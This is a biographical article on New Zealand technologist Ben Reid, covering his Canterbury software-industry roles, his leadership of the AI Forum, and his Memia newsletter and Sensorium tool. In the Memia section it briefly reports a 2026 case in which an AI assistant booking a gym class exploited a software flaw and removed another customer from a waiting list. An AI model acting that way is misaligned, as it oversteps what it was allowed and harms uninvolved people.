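# Ben Reid: New Zealand technologist, first executive director of the AI Forum and founder of Memia

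## Software, consulting and the Christchurch technology industry before 2017

Ben Reid is a New Zealand technology adviser, writer and speaker. He is best known as the first executive director of the Artificial Intelligence Forum of New Zealand, a member-funded association he led from 2017 to 2019, and as the author of Memia, a weekly newsletter on emerging technology he began in January 2020. Before 2017 he worked in software and consulting for more than two decades and became a prominent figure in the technology industry of Christchurch, the largest city in the South Island.

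### Early work in software

Reid taught himself to code as a young teenager on an Apple IIe, a 1980s home computer, according to *Here comes the future, ready or not*, a June 2024 profile in the magazine NZBusiness. He was also a philosophy student, according to the notes to *Futurist Ben Reid on the AI bubble, open source, and NZ's future*, a podcast interview that he republished on his own site. Neither source names a university or a year.

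BioTechNZ's *AI for Business*, the speaker notes for a 2018 event where Reid gave the opening remarks, credited him with a 24-year career in software development and technology consulting, which puts its start near 1994. Later biographies fit that date. Kete Books' *Ben Reid*, an author page on a New Zealand book site, gives him over 25 years' experience, and Essential Talent's *Technology Futurist, AI Forum NZ Founder & Fast Forward Aotearoa Author*, a speaker agency's page, gives him more than 30. All three texts are promotional and Reid is the likely source of each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

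Two of them list enterprise architecture among his skills. A software architect decides how the parts of one system fit together. An enterprise architect works across a whole organisation, identifying which systems hold which data and which parts of the business depend on them, and deciding what to connect, replace or retire. Such work is for large employers with many old systems, which is at least consistent with the clients BioTechNZ lists for Reid (multinational software vendors and government, as well as start-ups).

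None of the biographies names any of those clients or an employer. The public record identifies no company, project or city for his work from about 1994 to the middle of 2012. He may have spent part of that time overseas. Seeds' *Ben Reid on AI*, a 2019 podcast interview, covers his "journey to settle in New Zealand", so he evidently came from somewhere else, but the published notes include neither the place nor the year. The dated record begins in Christchurch in August 2012, when he was already chairing the local software industry's association.

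### The Canterbury Software Cluster

The Canterbury Software Cluster, an industry group for software firms in the region around Christchurch, launched in June 2001. One of its founders, Keith Cowan of the software company Jade, said in a press release on the New Zealand website Scoop that the group would help small firms, which tended to own "a hunk of great code", turn it into a product with an international sales channel. Volunteers ran the non-profit and held monthly networking evenings and, from 2002, an annual half-day conference called the Canterbury Software Summit.

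An earthquake in September 2010 disrupted that year's conference, and the organisers moved it to 26 October, as they explained in Scoop's *Canterbury Software Summit rescheduled*. A second earthquake struck at 12:51 pm on 22 February 2011, a time given at the head of that year's annual report from CPIT, the city's polytechnic. It did far more damage, and the city spent the following years demolishing and rebuilding its centre. The software association's members could sell to the world from any building with power and an internet connection, but they had to persuade skilled people to live in a damaged city.

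The Summit grew anyway, and nearly 500 people came in 2011, according to Canterbury Software Cluster's *Canterbury Software Summit 2012 Registrations Open* (2012). David Johnstone still chaired the committee in September 2011, when it announced that year's event in Scoop's *Canterbury Software Summit 2011 will be biggest ever*. Entry was free because sponsors were covering the cost. The 2012 press release, dated 3 August, is the earliest known document to name Reid as chair. The trade and business press picked it up within days. In *High-tech buzz, speakers galore for computer summit*, Hutching (2012) quoted Reid on how the profile of the 2011 event had made it easier to bring good speakers to Christchurch.

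Two days before the October 2012 Summit, Canterbury Software Cluster's *Record registrations for 2012 Canterbury Software Summit* (2012) reported 500 registrations, which the committee described as more than 10% above the previous record. That implies fewer than 455 people in 2011, which does not quite fit the figure of "nearly 500" for that year. Either "nearly 500" was a generous rounding or the committee was comparing registrations with attendance. In both cases the big jump happened in 2011, before Reid is known to have held the chair. His committee kept the audience and widened the programme.

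The theme in 2012 was "from Startup to Global". Jonty Kelt, a co-founder of the American company Group Commerce, and Steven Joyce, the minister for economic development, gave keynotes. The committee added a third stream to the business and technical sessions. It covered Agile, a family of methods in which programmers build software in short cycles and revise the plan after each one. AI had no heading in the programme. The closest topic was facial recognition research, which university commercialisation offices showed in the evening among other projects.

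For 2013 the committee added a fourth stream, on games and animation, with speakers from studios such as Grinding Gear Games. In Scoop's *Software Heroes to Present at the Canterbury Software Summit*, Reid presented each new stream as a response to demand from the local industry. Both of his Summits sold out. The conference then outgrew its venue and moved to the Air Force Museum as a full-day event, which Scoop's *Software Summit cleared for take-off* announced in September 2014. By then Geoff Brash, a co-founder of the search company SLI Systems, was chair, so Reid had held the post for between one and three years. Reid was still on the committee in April 2015.

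Sources differ on the Cluster's size in these years. Its press releases put membership at over 200 in 2012, while iStart's *Canterbury Software Summit takes inclusive approach to promote tech* reported 107 businesses and 76 individuals, or 183 in all, in October 2014. The conference reached well beyond the membership.

Reid's biographies call him a former chair of Canterbury Tech, but the group did not yet have that name during his documented time in the post. The Cluster adopted it on 4 April 2016, the date on MSC NewsWire's *Canterbury Tech new name for Software Cluster* (2016). In NZTech's article of the same title, Michael Trengrove, by then the chair, said that phones, robots and connected devices had mixed software with electronics and communications, and that the group wanted members who did not think of themselves as software companies. That September, more than 650 people attended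 the Summit, including the prime minister, John Key, who told Make Lemonade (2016) that it was a lot bigger than he had expected.

### The 2013 article and the consultancy behind it

Reid wrote an opinion piece about the industry for Computerworld shortly before the October 2013 Summit. He noted that two Canterbury software companies, SLI Systems and the crime-analytics firm Wynyard Group, had listed on the stock exchange that year and were together worth over NZ$240 million. Software as a whole, he wrote, contributed about NZ$880 million a year to the local economy, or 6% of Christchurch's GDP.

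Reid then turned to investors. The success of companies such as Xero, which makes accounting software, had led New Zealanders to see software as worth investing in. KiwiSaver, the national retirement savings scheme, was adding to the available capital, and more listings were on the way. A younger group of Christchurch firms had the technology, marketing and managers to follow. The weak point was the earliest stage of a company's life. Reid wanted more investment in "seed-stage" founders, who had little more than an idea and a prototype, so that they would get proper support and stay in Canterbury. He named the University of Canterbury's Hatchery incubator as an example.

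Reid ended his argument by presenting the rebuilt Christchurch as "a place where talent wants to live", which the scientist Sir Paul Callaghan had said New Zealand needed to be. His main example was the Enterprise Precinct and Innovation Campus (EPIC), a shared building for technology companies that had opened in October 2012. A year later it housed 19 companies and held weekly events.

The piece was partly an advertisement for the conference that Reid chaired, and he gave no source for the $880 million. The two figures in his claim imply a city economy of about $14.7 billion. The city's development agency, ChristchurchNZ, says in *Tech services* that the sector now accounts for $2.4 billion of GDP and over 15,000 jobs, but that covers all technology, not just software, so the difference does not measure growth. A company listed under Canterbury also did not necessarily have all its jobs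 there. Wynyard's chief executive wrote in 2015 that about 120 of its 260 staff worked in Christchurch.

Later evidence supports him on talent. Computerworld's *Resilient Christchurch ups the ante as Canterbury competes for top tech talent* (2015) reported a survey in which 78% of employers named finding qualified technology staff as the region's top business challenge. The shortage was real, and the survey suggests that the new building and the plan for a "city in a garden" had not solved it.

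Reid signed the 2013 article as chairman of the Cluster and as founder and principal consultant of Memia Ltd. This is the first dated appearance of the name Memia, which he later gave to his newsletter. The company then sold strategic advice to fast-growing software and technology businesses that wanted to succeed from New Zealand. Neither the description of the company nor the article mentions AI. Memia was in business more than three years before Reid joined the AI Forum and more than six years before the first newsletter. It is unclear how much earlier the company began, since no press account or biography gives a registration date.

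Reid's consulting business and his voluntary work supported each other. Chairing the software firms' association put him in a very good position to meet the kind of growing firms he advised, and the extra investment and talent he called for in public would have meant more potential clients. This does not make his arguments wrong, but he had a stake in the Christchurch software industry when he expressed optimism about it in these years.

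### Mapping the sector and funding it

Reid then founded Flux with Jason Bishop, a director of the Christchurch recruitment firm Sourced, to publish data on New Zealand's technology sector. Its first product was a report on Canterbury, which Bishop later dated to early 2014. The business magazine Idealog covered the report on 3 June 2014.

Computerworld reported at the launch that Flux's researchers had spent five months collecting publicly available information and had profiled around 500 organisations. They sorted these into software, electronics and manufacturing, health technology, agricultural technology, games, services, and an "ecosystem" category for public bodies, schools and industry associations. Reid conceded that the ecosystem organisations, which are included in the 500, were not strictly technology companies, and said their number was the main surprise of the exercise.

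The Canterbury Development Corporation, then the local economic development agency, supported the work. Reid called the result a "shop window", aimed particularly at skilled workers who were considering a move to Christchurch and wondered where else they could find a job if the first one failed. Bishop also had in mind school pupils and their parents, who he thought had little idea what careers the industry offered. Reid and Bishop promised regular online updates and an annual printed edition.

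Reid was franker about the earthquakes at this launch than he had been in print the year before. The 2013 article described the local infrastructure as "bouncing back stronger than ever". At the launch, he said the disaster had held back start-ups in the city for several years and new ones were only beginning to appear. He also thought the culture was changing, with a more adventurous group replacing the conservatives of the old Christchurch. He gave no numbers for either claim, and the Flux report could not have supplied them because it profiled the sector at a single moment.

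A year later the Development Corporation was drafting a strategy for the sector and consulting people online. *Introduce yourself*, a post by one of its advisers, Kylie (2015), asked participants to say who they were. Reid said he was managing director of Memia Consulting, with an office at EPIC, and a committee member of the Cluster "and more recently Canterbury Angels". He hoped the city's technology companies would create lasting wealth that stayed in the region.

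Canterbury Angels was a direct answer to the gap Reid had pointed to in 2013. Angel investors put their own money into very young companies, usually before a bank or venture capital fund will consider them, and a network lets them hear pitches together and share the work of checking a company. The group called itself the city's newest angel network when it advertised its third investment evening, held in October, apparently in 2015. Founders pitched, guests signed confidentiality agreements at the door, and two veterans of angel investing spoke, Bill Payne from the United States and Nelson Gray from Scotland. The invitation gave a contact address at the Development Corporation, which had also sponsored Reid's 2012 Summit and backed Flux.

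BioTechNZ describes Reid as the "establishment Chairman" of the network (formally Canterbury Angel Investors Inc.), and Essential Talent also lists him as a former chair. In April 2015 he described himself as a committee member, so he may have become chair later that year or simply not mentioned the role. Neither biography gives his length of service or the companies that members funded under him. NBR's *Camille Hunt to lead Mainland Angel Investors Canterbury chapter* (2024) reported that Mainland Angel Investors, a larger South Island group, absorbed the network in 2024, several years after his time there.

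## Leading the AI Forum of New Zealand, 2017 to 2019

In mid-2017 Reid moved from Canterbury's industry groups to a national one, the AI Forum. This member-funded non-profit brings together technology companies, firms that use AI, investors, researchers and regulators. According to *AI Forum of New Zealand*, a short profile on the public data site Figure.NZ, the Forum promotes the economic opportunities of AI and works to help society adapt to it. Those aims can conflict, and Reid spoke for both for more than two years.

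### The launch and the founder question

NZTech, the national technology industry body, backed the Forum from the start. Computerworld reported before the launch that the Forum would join the NZ Technology Alliance, a group of associations that NZTech manages and supports. Stu Christie, an investment manager at the New Zealand Venture Investment Fund, chaired the Forum. In Scoop's *National AI group launching next month* (2017), Christie said the Forum would help direct government policy and pointed out that other countries were already building national strategies.

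The AI Forum launched in Wellington on 7 June 2017. Politicians, officials and technology companies attended, and the minister Paul Goldsmith gave a speech. In the trade press article *NZTech sets up AI Forum*, Jackson (2017) thought NZTech was "over-egging the pudding" when it called AI the world's fastest-growing disruptive technology without offering evidence.

Reid signed the Forum's first newsletter, *Join The AI Conversation, Connect And Be Involved!* (2017), as executive director. He wrote that the Forum had launched "last month" and advertised an event on 20 July, so the newsletter dates from the first three weeks of July. No announcement of his appointment is known, and it is unclear whether he already held the post on launch night.

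Scoop's *NZ aspiring to be southern hemisphere's AI capital* (2017), a press release from the week before the launch, credits NZTech with initiating the Forum. Jackson quoted a slightly broader description from NZTech, "a collaboration between NZTech, the government and AI tech leaders". Neither text mentions Reid. The speaker agency Essential Talent calls him the Forum's founder, but nothing from the time puts him among the founders. However, NZTech had its own reasons to take the credit, and Reid may have helped behind the scenes before June.

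Reid's accurate title is founding executive director, which Essential Talent also uses. NBR's *Trio of NZ business women lead AI in NZ* (2019) and eCommerceNews New Zealand's *Trio of businesswomen to lead AI Forum of New Zealand* (2019) both call him the "inaugural" executive director. The two articles are worded so similarly that they evidently share a press release, so they count as one source.

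### *Shaping a Future New Zealand*

Reid's main task in his first year was a study of AI in New Zealand, which the Forum had begun by July 2017 and published in May 2018. *Shaping a Future New Zealand* (2018) credits him with "collating the final report", which means he assembled other people's research. The market research firm IDC did the interviews and surveys, and the consultancy Sapere and an independent economist, Aaron Schiff, did the economic analysis. Graeme Muller, the chief executive of NZTech, was one of two editors.

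IDC interviewed 46 people involved with AI in New Zealand and ran an online survey of 20 questions. It added 50 New Zealand responses from a wider Asia-Pacific survey. In all, 52% of respondents said that AI was, or would be, a game changer for their organisation. That figure is probably too high for New Zealand business as a whole, because the Asia-Pacific survey excluded anyone who did not intend to adopt AI and the online survey drew mostly on technically advanced sectors, as the Forum acknowledged.

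The same bias makes some of the less positive results more convincing. Even in this keen group, only 36% said their company's board was discussing AI, and 78% said parts of the business did not understand it. Although 68% worried that AI would make biased, unfair or inaccurate decisions, only 15% of the firms planning to use it intended to set up an ethics committee.

The economic estimate came from a growth model by the American economist Robin Hanson, which treats AI as an additional supply of labour. Without AI, an industry's output grows only with the human workforce, ordinary capital and general technology. If AI can do some of the industry's job types, firms can also add computer "labour", which gets cheaper every year, and output grows faster. Sapere calculated both growth rates for 18 industries and assumed each industry would move gradually from the slower rate to the faster one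 between 2015 and 2035.

Sapere estimated a gain in GDP of between NZ$22.5 billion and NZ$53.6 billion by 2035, in 2015 dollars. The range is wide because Sapere used low and high estimates of how much human labour AI could replace. The Forum printed only the top figure on its page of key highlights, as "up to $54 billion". The model assumes that people whose tasks go to AI move to equally productive work, so it cannot show that they will. The Forum called this assumption crucial.

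The Forum argued separately that AI would not lead to mass unemployment. Mobile phones, home broadband and business computing had each taken about 13 years to spread through New Zealand. Firms would then need another 10 to 25 years to reorganise around AI, much as manufacturers had needed decades to redesign their factories around electric motors. The Forum reasoned that even if AI eliminated a million jobs over 40 years, ordinary economic change would eliminate more than 10 million in that time.

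This argument has two weaknesses. The Forum's count of jobs that normally disappear, around half a million a year, includes seasonal and temporary work, so it greatly overstates how many people have to change occupation. The timing also does not fit the GDP estimate. Sapere assumed that AI uptake would reach half its maximum by 2025 and its maximum by 2035, and the GDP gain comes from replacing labour. If New Zealand gets the $54 billion by 2035, most of the displacement would also have happened by then, so workers would not have 40 years to adjust.

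The Forum acknowledged that the change would hurt some workers. It cited an OECD finding that displaced workers in New Zealand lost more earnings than those in other countries, and noted that half of them got no redundancy pay. It also proposed that policymakers agree in advance on "trigger points" for stronger measures if the damage was worse than expected.

Its 14 recommendations began with a coordinated national AI strategy. The Forum also wanted more public data, "data trusts" to let companies and agencies exchange data safely, a pilot programme to teach AI in schools, and more AI courses at universities. It asked for a review of copyright limits on data mining and of how the national no-fault accident insurance scheme would handle driverless vehicles. It also suggested that New Zealand take a more prominent role in seeking a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

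Much of the money for the study came from organisations with a stake in its findings. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), NZTech, ANZ Bank, Auckland's economic development agency, Google, IBM and Microsoft all supported it. The case studies included Microsoft's forecasting software, IBM's work on skin cancer detection and Google's machine learning tools. Christie's introduction called the Forum a "trusted independent body", but while it was independent of any single company, it was hardly independent of the industry. MBIE staff provided a useful check by reviewing the economics, although their ministry was also a funder.

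### What the government did with it

The government website Digital.govt.nz featured Reid talking about the report. In a newsletter from about June 2018, Reid (2018) noted that the digital services minister, Clare Curran, had announced an audit of every algorithm used across government. The report covered this area and had been published within weeks of the announcement, but there is no evidence that it prompted the audit.

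Progress on a national AI strategy was slower. The Forum had wanted the country's new chief technology officer to champion AI across the public sector, but in September 2018 Reid wrote about the "continued uncertainty" over who would get the job. In October he attended a workshop on a new government digital strategy to replace one from 2013, according to the news archive of the AI Forum of New Zealand. By October 2019 the Department of Internal Affairs was working with the World Economic Forum on how to regulate AI, and more than 50 guests attended an event for the project on 30 October. New Zealand still had no national AI strategy when Reid left, 18 months after his report made one its first recommendation.

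The Forum also pursued the recommendations itself. In June 2018 Reid invited volunteers to join six working groups, one for each theme of the report (Reid, 2018), and the groups held their first summit that September. He also maintained a map of organisations working with or investing in AI, which grew from 104 entries in January 2018 to 194 in October. Reid took this as a sign of rapid growth in the industry, but some of the increase must have come from finding more existing organisations, since the Forum was asking them to put themselves forward.

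More research came out in Reid's last months at the Forum. On 16 September 2019 Seeds released an interview with him about *Towards Our Intelligent Future*, the Forum's new "AI roadmap" for the country. In October he presented a survey of employers by the working group on talent. The group found that demand for AI specialists was growing and senior people were hard to recruit, but few firms planned to train their existing staff. Reports on health and agriculture were due for launch on 22 and 30 October, according to the Forum's newsletter. A report on banking and insurance followed after he left.

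### Reid's public case for AI

In these years Reid mainly argued that New Zealand should adopt AI faster. He said in Scoop's *More Kiwis buying into artificial intelligence* (2017) that companies and the government had "yet to engage significantly" and that boards still had to work out what AI meant for their strategies. His examples were mostly local and practical, such as software that reads invoices or recognises the calls of threatened birds. He was sometimes cautious about timing, saying that a New Zealand company's self-driving shuttles might not run on city streets for many years and would suit retirement villages and airports first.

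He expected AI to bring large gains in health, education and transport. He thought hospitals had been slow to adopt it, and in October 2018 he was due to speak to a teachers' conference about using it to improve learning. That December, Reid (2018) suggested fewer road deaths, lower imprisonment rates and cleaner water as national goals for the technology. He also came to describe data and skills as infrastructure, which a country should plan and pay for as it does roads, ports and power networks. This meant the government should do more than remove obstacles for business, and it was probably the most distinctive idea in his public comments of the period.

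Reid told the student journalist Hempleman, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the worry about jobs was valid but the outcome was less certain than people often thought. Cars had put blacksmiths out of work, he said, but had created jobs for mechanics and road builders. The comparison shows that new kinds of work can replace old ones, but blacksmiths did not have to compete with a machine that could also learn the mechanic's job. In August 2018 Reid recommended the British economist Adair Turner's work on automation and inequality to members. Soon afterwards Reid (2018) cited OECD evidence that automation was creating more jobs than it destroyed, and added that the new jobs were concentrating in fewer regions.

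Reid named greater inequality and unemployment as risks as early as October 2017. On ethics, he mostly favoured openness and shared standards. In *AI Forum in Otago*, a newsletter from November 2018, he praised the social development ministry for publishing explanations of how its predictive models worked. The Forum had joined the Partnership on AI, an international body that Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies set up to develop good practice. Reid attended the Partnership's 2019 meeting in London and was impressed by how many speakers were applying civil rights principles to AI.

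Boyd and Wilson (2017) wanted much more attention paid to the dangers of AI. In *Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that New Zealand's government was "strikingly upbeat" and had said little about risk. They discussed biased decisions, mass manipulation through social media, economic upheaval, and AI systems that might threaten human survival by pursuing the wrong goals. They noted that the Forum meant to supply evidence against "AI doomsayers", but they criticised the government, not the Forum, and called for more ventures like it.

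The 2018 report partly addressed their concerns, with recommendations on ethics and autonomous weapons and a warning about malicious uses of AI. It did not examine whether AI could threaten human survival. The AI Forum of New Zealand discussed "malevolent superintelligence" in its chapter on barriers to adoption, and complained that the public dispute between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg was mystifying AI. The dispute may well have mystified business audiences in 2018, but that does not answer the argument that very capable systems could be dangerous.

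### The handover to Emma Naji

Reid was still writing to members as head of the Forum in the first half of October 2019. His successor, Emma Naji, wrote her first newsletter as director, *Seasonal Changes*, between about 18 and 20 November, just after the annual meeting. The Forum's undated announcement of her appointment must date from about those weeks. Naji was a computer scientist who had founded a drone company in Britain and a consultancy, the AI Advisory, in New Zealand. She had already written to members earlier that year, as guest author of a newsletter in Reid's place.

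In *AI Forum announces new Executive Director*, the AI Forum of New Zealand said Reid was leaving for "a new challenge in the New Zealand technology sector", which it did not name. Naji wrote in November that he was on sabbatical in Nepal. In December, NBR reported the Forum's statement that Reid and Christie had both stepped aside because of other business commitments, and had signalled this months earlier to allow an orderly succession. These explanations are compatible, and no source mentions a dispute.

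Naji said she wanted to take the Forum "from think-tank to do-tank", and promised events on putting AI to use. This was slightly unfair to Reid, whose working groups had been meeting for a year, though most of what the Forum produced in his last months was more reports.

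## The Memia newsletter, Fast Forward Aotearoa and Sensorium, 2020 to 2026

Reid sent out the first issue of the Memia newsletter, with about ten links, on 15 January 2020, about two months after Emma Naji succeeded him at the AI Forum. He published it on Substack, a platform for free and paid email newsletters. In Memia's *Into 2026* (2026), a look back at the first six years, he wrote that the newsletter grew out of "learning out loud". Writing every week makes him work out which developments in AI and other new technology matter, and readers see the results.

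Reid is open about the learning also helping him commercially. Staying up to date helps with his paid talks and strategy work, and the newsletter brings him contacts who sometimes offer him more work. He wrote that his goal had moved from making money to learning as much as possible, and that for some reason this helped with the money too. This is probably because a weekly email about AI keeps his name in front of people who hire speakers and advisers.

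BusinessDesk, a New Zealand business news site, called the newsletter "influential" in 2023 when introducing Reid as a podcast guest. By early 2026 it had just over 3,000 recipients, so any influence it has must depend more on who receives it than on the size of its audience.

### How an issue comes together

Reid starts by collecting articles. At the beginning of 2026 he was following more than 30 RSS feeds, which automatically list a website's new articles. They brought in over 2,000 articles a week from technology and science sites such as Phys.org, The Register and Rest of World. He added what he came across on Google News and his social networks. He tries to find the original paper for scientific claims. He was still looking for reliable sources on China and the European Union.

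Software then sorts the stories into 11 sections and 90 subsections, summarises each story and attaches a link. Reid comments on the ones that interest him most. The finished email had more than 150 stories. Much of the newsletter is about AI. The "weak signals" section covers early signs of change in other fields, including robotics, biotechnology and quantum computing, and "Zeitgeist" covers climate, population and geopolitical news that Reid thinks the mainstream media neglect.

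An item from August 2026, in issue 32 of Memia (2026), is typical. An Australian man had asked his AI assistant to book a gym class, and the assistant exploited a flaw in the booking software and removed another customer from the waiting list. The item summarises the story and links to two news reports and further AI analysis. Reid commented that AI agents would expose how many holes there are in the world's software, and wondered if internet banking would be next.

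At its peak the newsletter took Reid more than 16 hours a week, too much to fit around his paid work. By the end of 2025 he had cut this to five or six. He credits automation with making him over ten times as productive, but his hours fell by only about two-thirds. The gain exceeds ten times only if the 150 stories are compared with the ten links of 2020, and a machine summary is a different product from a link that someone has read and chosen by hand.

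The competition also changed. In 2020 Reid saw only a few weekly newsletters of similar quality, including those by the technology analysts Azeem Azhar, Benedict Evans and Ben Thompson. By 2026 he was receiving at least 50 AI newsletters a week, many with machine-written summaries, and his own new sign-ups were levelling off. He accepted that readers could now ask a chatbot for a daily news summary, but thought he could still offer them a particular "taste" in stories and an editor whose agenda they knew.

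### Sensorium

Sensorium is the software that does the sorting and summarising. Reid opened an early test version to paying subscribers on 13 April 2025, somewhat later than he had planned (Reid, 2025, *Introducing Memia Sensorium*). He presented it as a set of AI tools that would help organisations and online communities "separate the signal from the noise". By early 2026 he was describing a more personal purpose. He wanted to control the algorithm that decides what information reaches him, rather than leave that to technology companies that keep their algorithms secret and may want to shape his beliefs. He still finds stories through X, LinkedIn and Google News, and admits that their algorithms are often better than he is at identifying what he likes.

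AI wrote almost all of Sensorium's code. Reid took up programming again in 2025 through "vibe coding", in which a person describes in ordinary language what a program should do and an AI model writes it. Sensorium took up the time he had spent on longer Sunday essays, so Memia covered more subjects in less depth. He called this the main compromise of the year. He also had no energy left for his usual annual review.

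Reid also acknowledges that language models sometimes add things that are not in the article they are summarising. By July 2026 each issue carried a notice that he now largely produced the newsletter with Sensorium, and that readers should expect errors and click through to the originals. The warning is honest, but it leaves much of the checking to readers. Reid says a hardcore group of them gets through a whole issue in under half an hour. With 150 stories, that is less than 12 seconds each, which is too little time to check the originals.

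In issue 27 of Memia (2026), Reid described his thesis for the newsletter and the software as "compress as much as possible, but minimise lossiness". An item published a month later shows some loss. According to its headline, OpenAI had halted development of its Astra model, but the word was "paused" in the text below and "slowed" in the headline of one of the linked news reports. A reader who was skimming would have taken away the strongest of these three claims.

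### From newsletter series to book

Before he built Sensorium, Reid wrote a second Substack series, Fast Forward Aotearoa, about New Zealand's technological future. Aotearoa is the Māori name for the country. He usually published every week or two, reaching issue 39 by mid-May 2023 and issue 47 on 31 July. He wrote about universities and AI, New Zealand's position between China and the United States, and the country's "strategic cruise control", a phrase that became central to how he explained his book, also called Fast Forward Aotearoa.

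*Fast Forward Aotearoa Digital Book Release* (Reid, 2024) announced the book's launch on 5 March 2024 at Tūranga, Christchurch's central library. Orders for the paperback opened on 8 April. Reid published it through his own company, Memia Ltd. It has 600 pages, 840 footnotes and 42 illustrations that the artist Sam Ragnarsson made with AI. Reid meant it as a reference book to dip into, covering 20 "exponential technologies", roughly those whose capabilities he expects to keep multiplying.

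In *Fast Forward Aotearoa*, Reid (2024) argues that technology is speeding up while the world faces a "polycrisis" of environmental damage, political instability and power concentrated in giant technology companies. He thinks New Zealand is poorly prepared because its government, businesses and schools hardly think strategically about technology. After a talk at the Canterbury Tech Summit, a conference he had once run, he told the journalist Dangerfield that the export economy still followed a pattern set by the first shipment of frozen meat more than a century earlier. The country sells meat, milk, wood and wine and gets most of its technology from five large American companies. Reid asked whether New Zealand still had economic sovereignty.

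His answer is a national technology strategy of "10 missions and 100 technology solutions", with new investment in the country's ability to anticipate and build technology. Reid hopes this would turn the crisis into a "Poly-opportunity". He also asks where New Zealand wants to be in the chain of production. A country can make a product, the machine that makes the product, or the system that builds the machine. Each step away from the product requires more knowledge and is harder for competitors to copy. In a June 2024 webinar, he suggested that the country's exports should be lighter, less bulky and richer in information, according to the AI-written summary he published with the recording in *Memia Podcasts*. This was an old theme for him. He had quoted Sir Paul Callaghan in his 2013 article on Christchurch, and "get off the grass", Callaghan's slogan for an economy less dependent on farming,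 came up again in the 2023 BusinessDesk interview.

In an interview about the book, Reid told NZBusiness that AI could measure carbon emissions, count dolphins and find wilding pines, self-seeded conifers that spread across open country. He also wanted to automate large parts of government services completely, and justified this to NZBusiness by saying that every business was already doing the same. In a panel discussion the following year, he gave permit approvals and benefit calculations as examples. His comparison with business overlooks the fact that people who depend on a benefit cannot switch to another government if theirs automates badly, the way customers can leave a company.

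Some of this was a change from his AI Forum years. The Forum had promoted its 2018 report by citing a large possible gain in GDP. In 2024 Reid asked why New Zealanders were "hypnotised" by GDP, whose growth had so far come with rising greenhouse gas emissions. He also said the country had missed its chance to invest in AI about five years earlier because it "just didn't see it coming", though his own report had called on the government to adopt a national AI strategy.

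The only known press verdict is favourable. Peter Griffin of BusinessDesk called the book "a techno-optimist's manifesto" and thought it made a compelling case that New Zealand urgently needed to catch up, although Reid might be "50 years ahead of most of us". These remarks come from the book's publicity, which quotes only a sentence or two. Griffin was also a sympathetic critic who had Reid on his podcast in 2023 and, as BusinessDesk noted, again to discuss the book. No known review tests the 100 solutions or estimates their cost.

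### Independence, neutrality and sovereignty

Reid takes no advertising, and some readers pay for subscriptions. He says this lets him write without adjusting his views to suit business or the establishment. He also uses the newsletter to promote his own speaking work, which gives him some reason to keep potential clients interested. In August 2026 he reminded readers that he was available for conference talks in October and November.

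He presents his distance from the industry as another strength. He describes himself as a "bungee" stretched between New Zealand and the AI companies of Silicon Valley and China, and believes an outsider can be more objective than "patriotic" sources in the United States or China. But he works almost entirely from public material, so he depends on what the companies and other journalists choose to publish.

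Reid claims to be neutral. He regards most "raw" technologies as neutral tools and would "judge the user, not the tech". On most ethical issues he prefers to ask questions instead of taking a firm position, and he treats American and Chinese technology alike. Yet in the same passage of Memia he wrote that American AI models obviously contain American values and Chinese models Chinese ones.

These statements are hard to reconcile when applied to AI. If a model's training has given it values, two people with the same intentions can get different answers from an American model and a Chinese one, and their intentions will not explain the difference. Reid could reply that a trained model is no longer a "raw" technology, but that exception would cover most of what he writes about in his newsletter. His even-handedness between the two countries is easier to defend, because he can distrust both sets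 of values equally.

Reid proposes using AI that is fully local and open-source, which he calls the only way to be neutral. The Chinese models he mentions are mostly "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and run the finished model. A fully open-source model also comes with its training code and data, so outsiders can see how it was made and build their own version. That would give New Zealanders control over a model's values, but even a model trained in Christchurch would reflect the choices of the people who trained it.

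Reid argues for technological sovereignty, by which he means that people, firms and countries should control the technology they depend on. For New Zealand, he has discussed open-source software, local alternatives to the giant cloud companies, and a data centre that the government would build for itself. He has installed Linux, a free operating system, on his own old computers and replaced online subscriptions with programs he runs at home. He concedes that fully local AI is harder to use and still some way behind the best models. He also recommends Claude Code, a product of the American company Anthropic, for writing programs to replace subscriptions, so his approach still depends partly on the companies he wants to be independent of.

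Events in 2026 strengthened the national argument. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and Chinese officials discussed keeping their country's best models from foreigners. In July, Reid used Memia to urge countries outside the United States and China to invest heavily in a "third way" of fully open-source AI. The next month he dismissed Australian official guidance on foreign control of AI as possibly "institutional theatre", since Australia had neither a credible AI industry nor rules requiring open-source software. He may well be right, but he is taking firm policy positions here, well beyond asking questions. He openly favours open source, though he is fairly neutral between Washington and Beijing.

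### The plans for 2026

At the start of 2026 Reid listed his plans for Memia that year. The main one was to rely on AI for the weekly summaries, which he was doing by July. He also intended to scan at least ten times as many sources or stories. Mid-year figures appear in the notices at the top of issues 27, 30, 31 and 32.

| | News feeds | Articles scanned in the week | Stories in the issue | Share kept |
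|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | over 30 | over 2,000 | over 150 | about 7.5% |
| Issue 27 (July) | over 60 | 3,446 | 207 | 6.0% |
| Issue 30 | over 65 | 4,309 | 279 | 6.5% |
| Issue 31 | over 68 | 3,165 | 274 | 8.7% |
| Issue 32 (August) | over 70 | 3,733 | 255 | 6.8% |

By August the number of feeds had slightly more than doubled and the number of articles had nearly doubled, far short of a tenfold increase. He kept about the same share of stories, so the extra scanning made the emails longer without making the selection stricter. This worked against his aim of compression, and in July he began cutting some sections to bare links to make the newsletter easier to digest. He did keep his promise to put more of the material on the Memia website, where anyone can follow a live feed of stories and paying subscribers can search the newsletter's archive.

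Reid also said he would publish Sensorium's code after tidying it up, so others could run it on their own computers. No release is known, and in July subscribers still had to email him for an invitation to the test version. In his argument about sovereignty, he warns people against AI editors whose workings they cannot inspect, but his own readers are relying on one until he releases the code.

The monthly Fast Forward Aotearoa newsletter, which he hoped to revive for New Zealand's election year, had not reappeared by April. He had bought the web address ffwd.world for a possible second book but doubted he could face writing it, and there is no sign that he has. The main Memia newsletter was still weekly in August 2026, though issue 30 was late. Issue 32 is the latest known, so it is unconfirmed whether the newsletter was still weekly in December.

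## Advising, speaking and public comment on AI, 2020 to 2026

Reid called consulting and speaking his day job in Memia (2023), his review of that year. He wrote that the rush of interest in generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound, had made the work far more involved.

### His current roles

Reid advises senior leadership teams on technology strategy through his company, Memia. Kete Books lists the regions he works in as New Zealand, Australia and the Asia-Pacific. A newer biography in *Changing Paradigms*, Christchurch lawyer Steven Moe's 2026 collection of essays for charities and businesses, lists the Asia-Pacific and Europe. Neither names a client.

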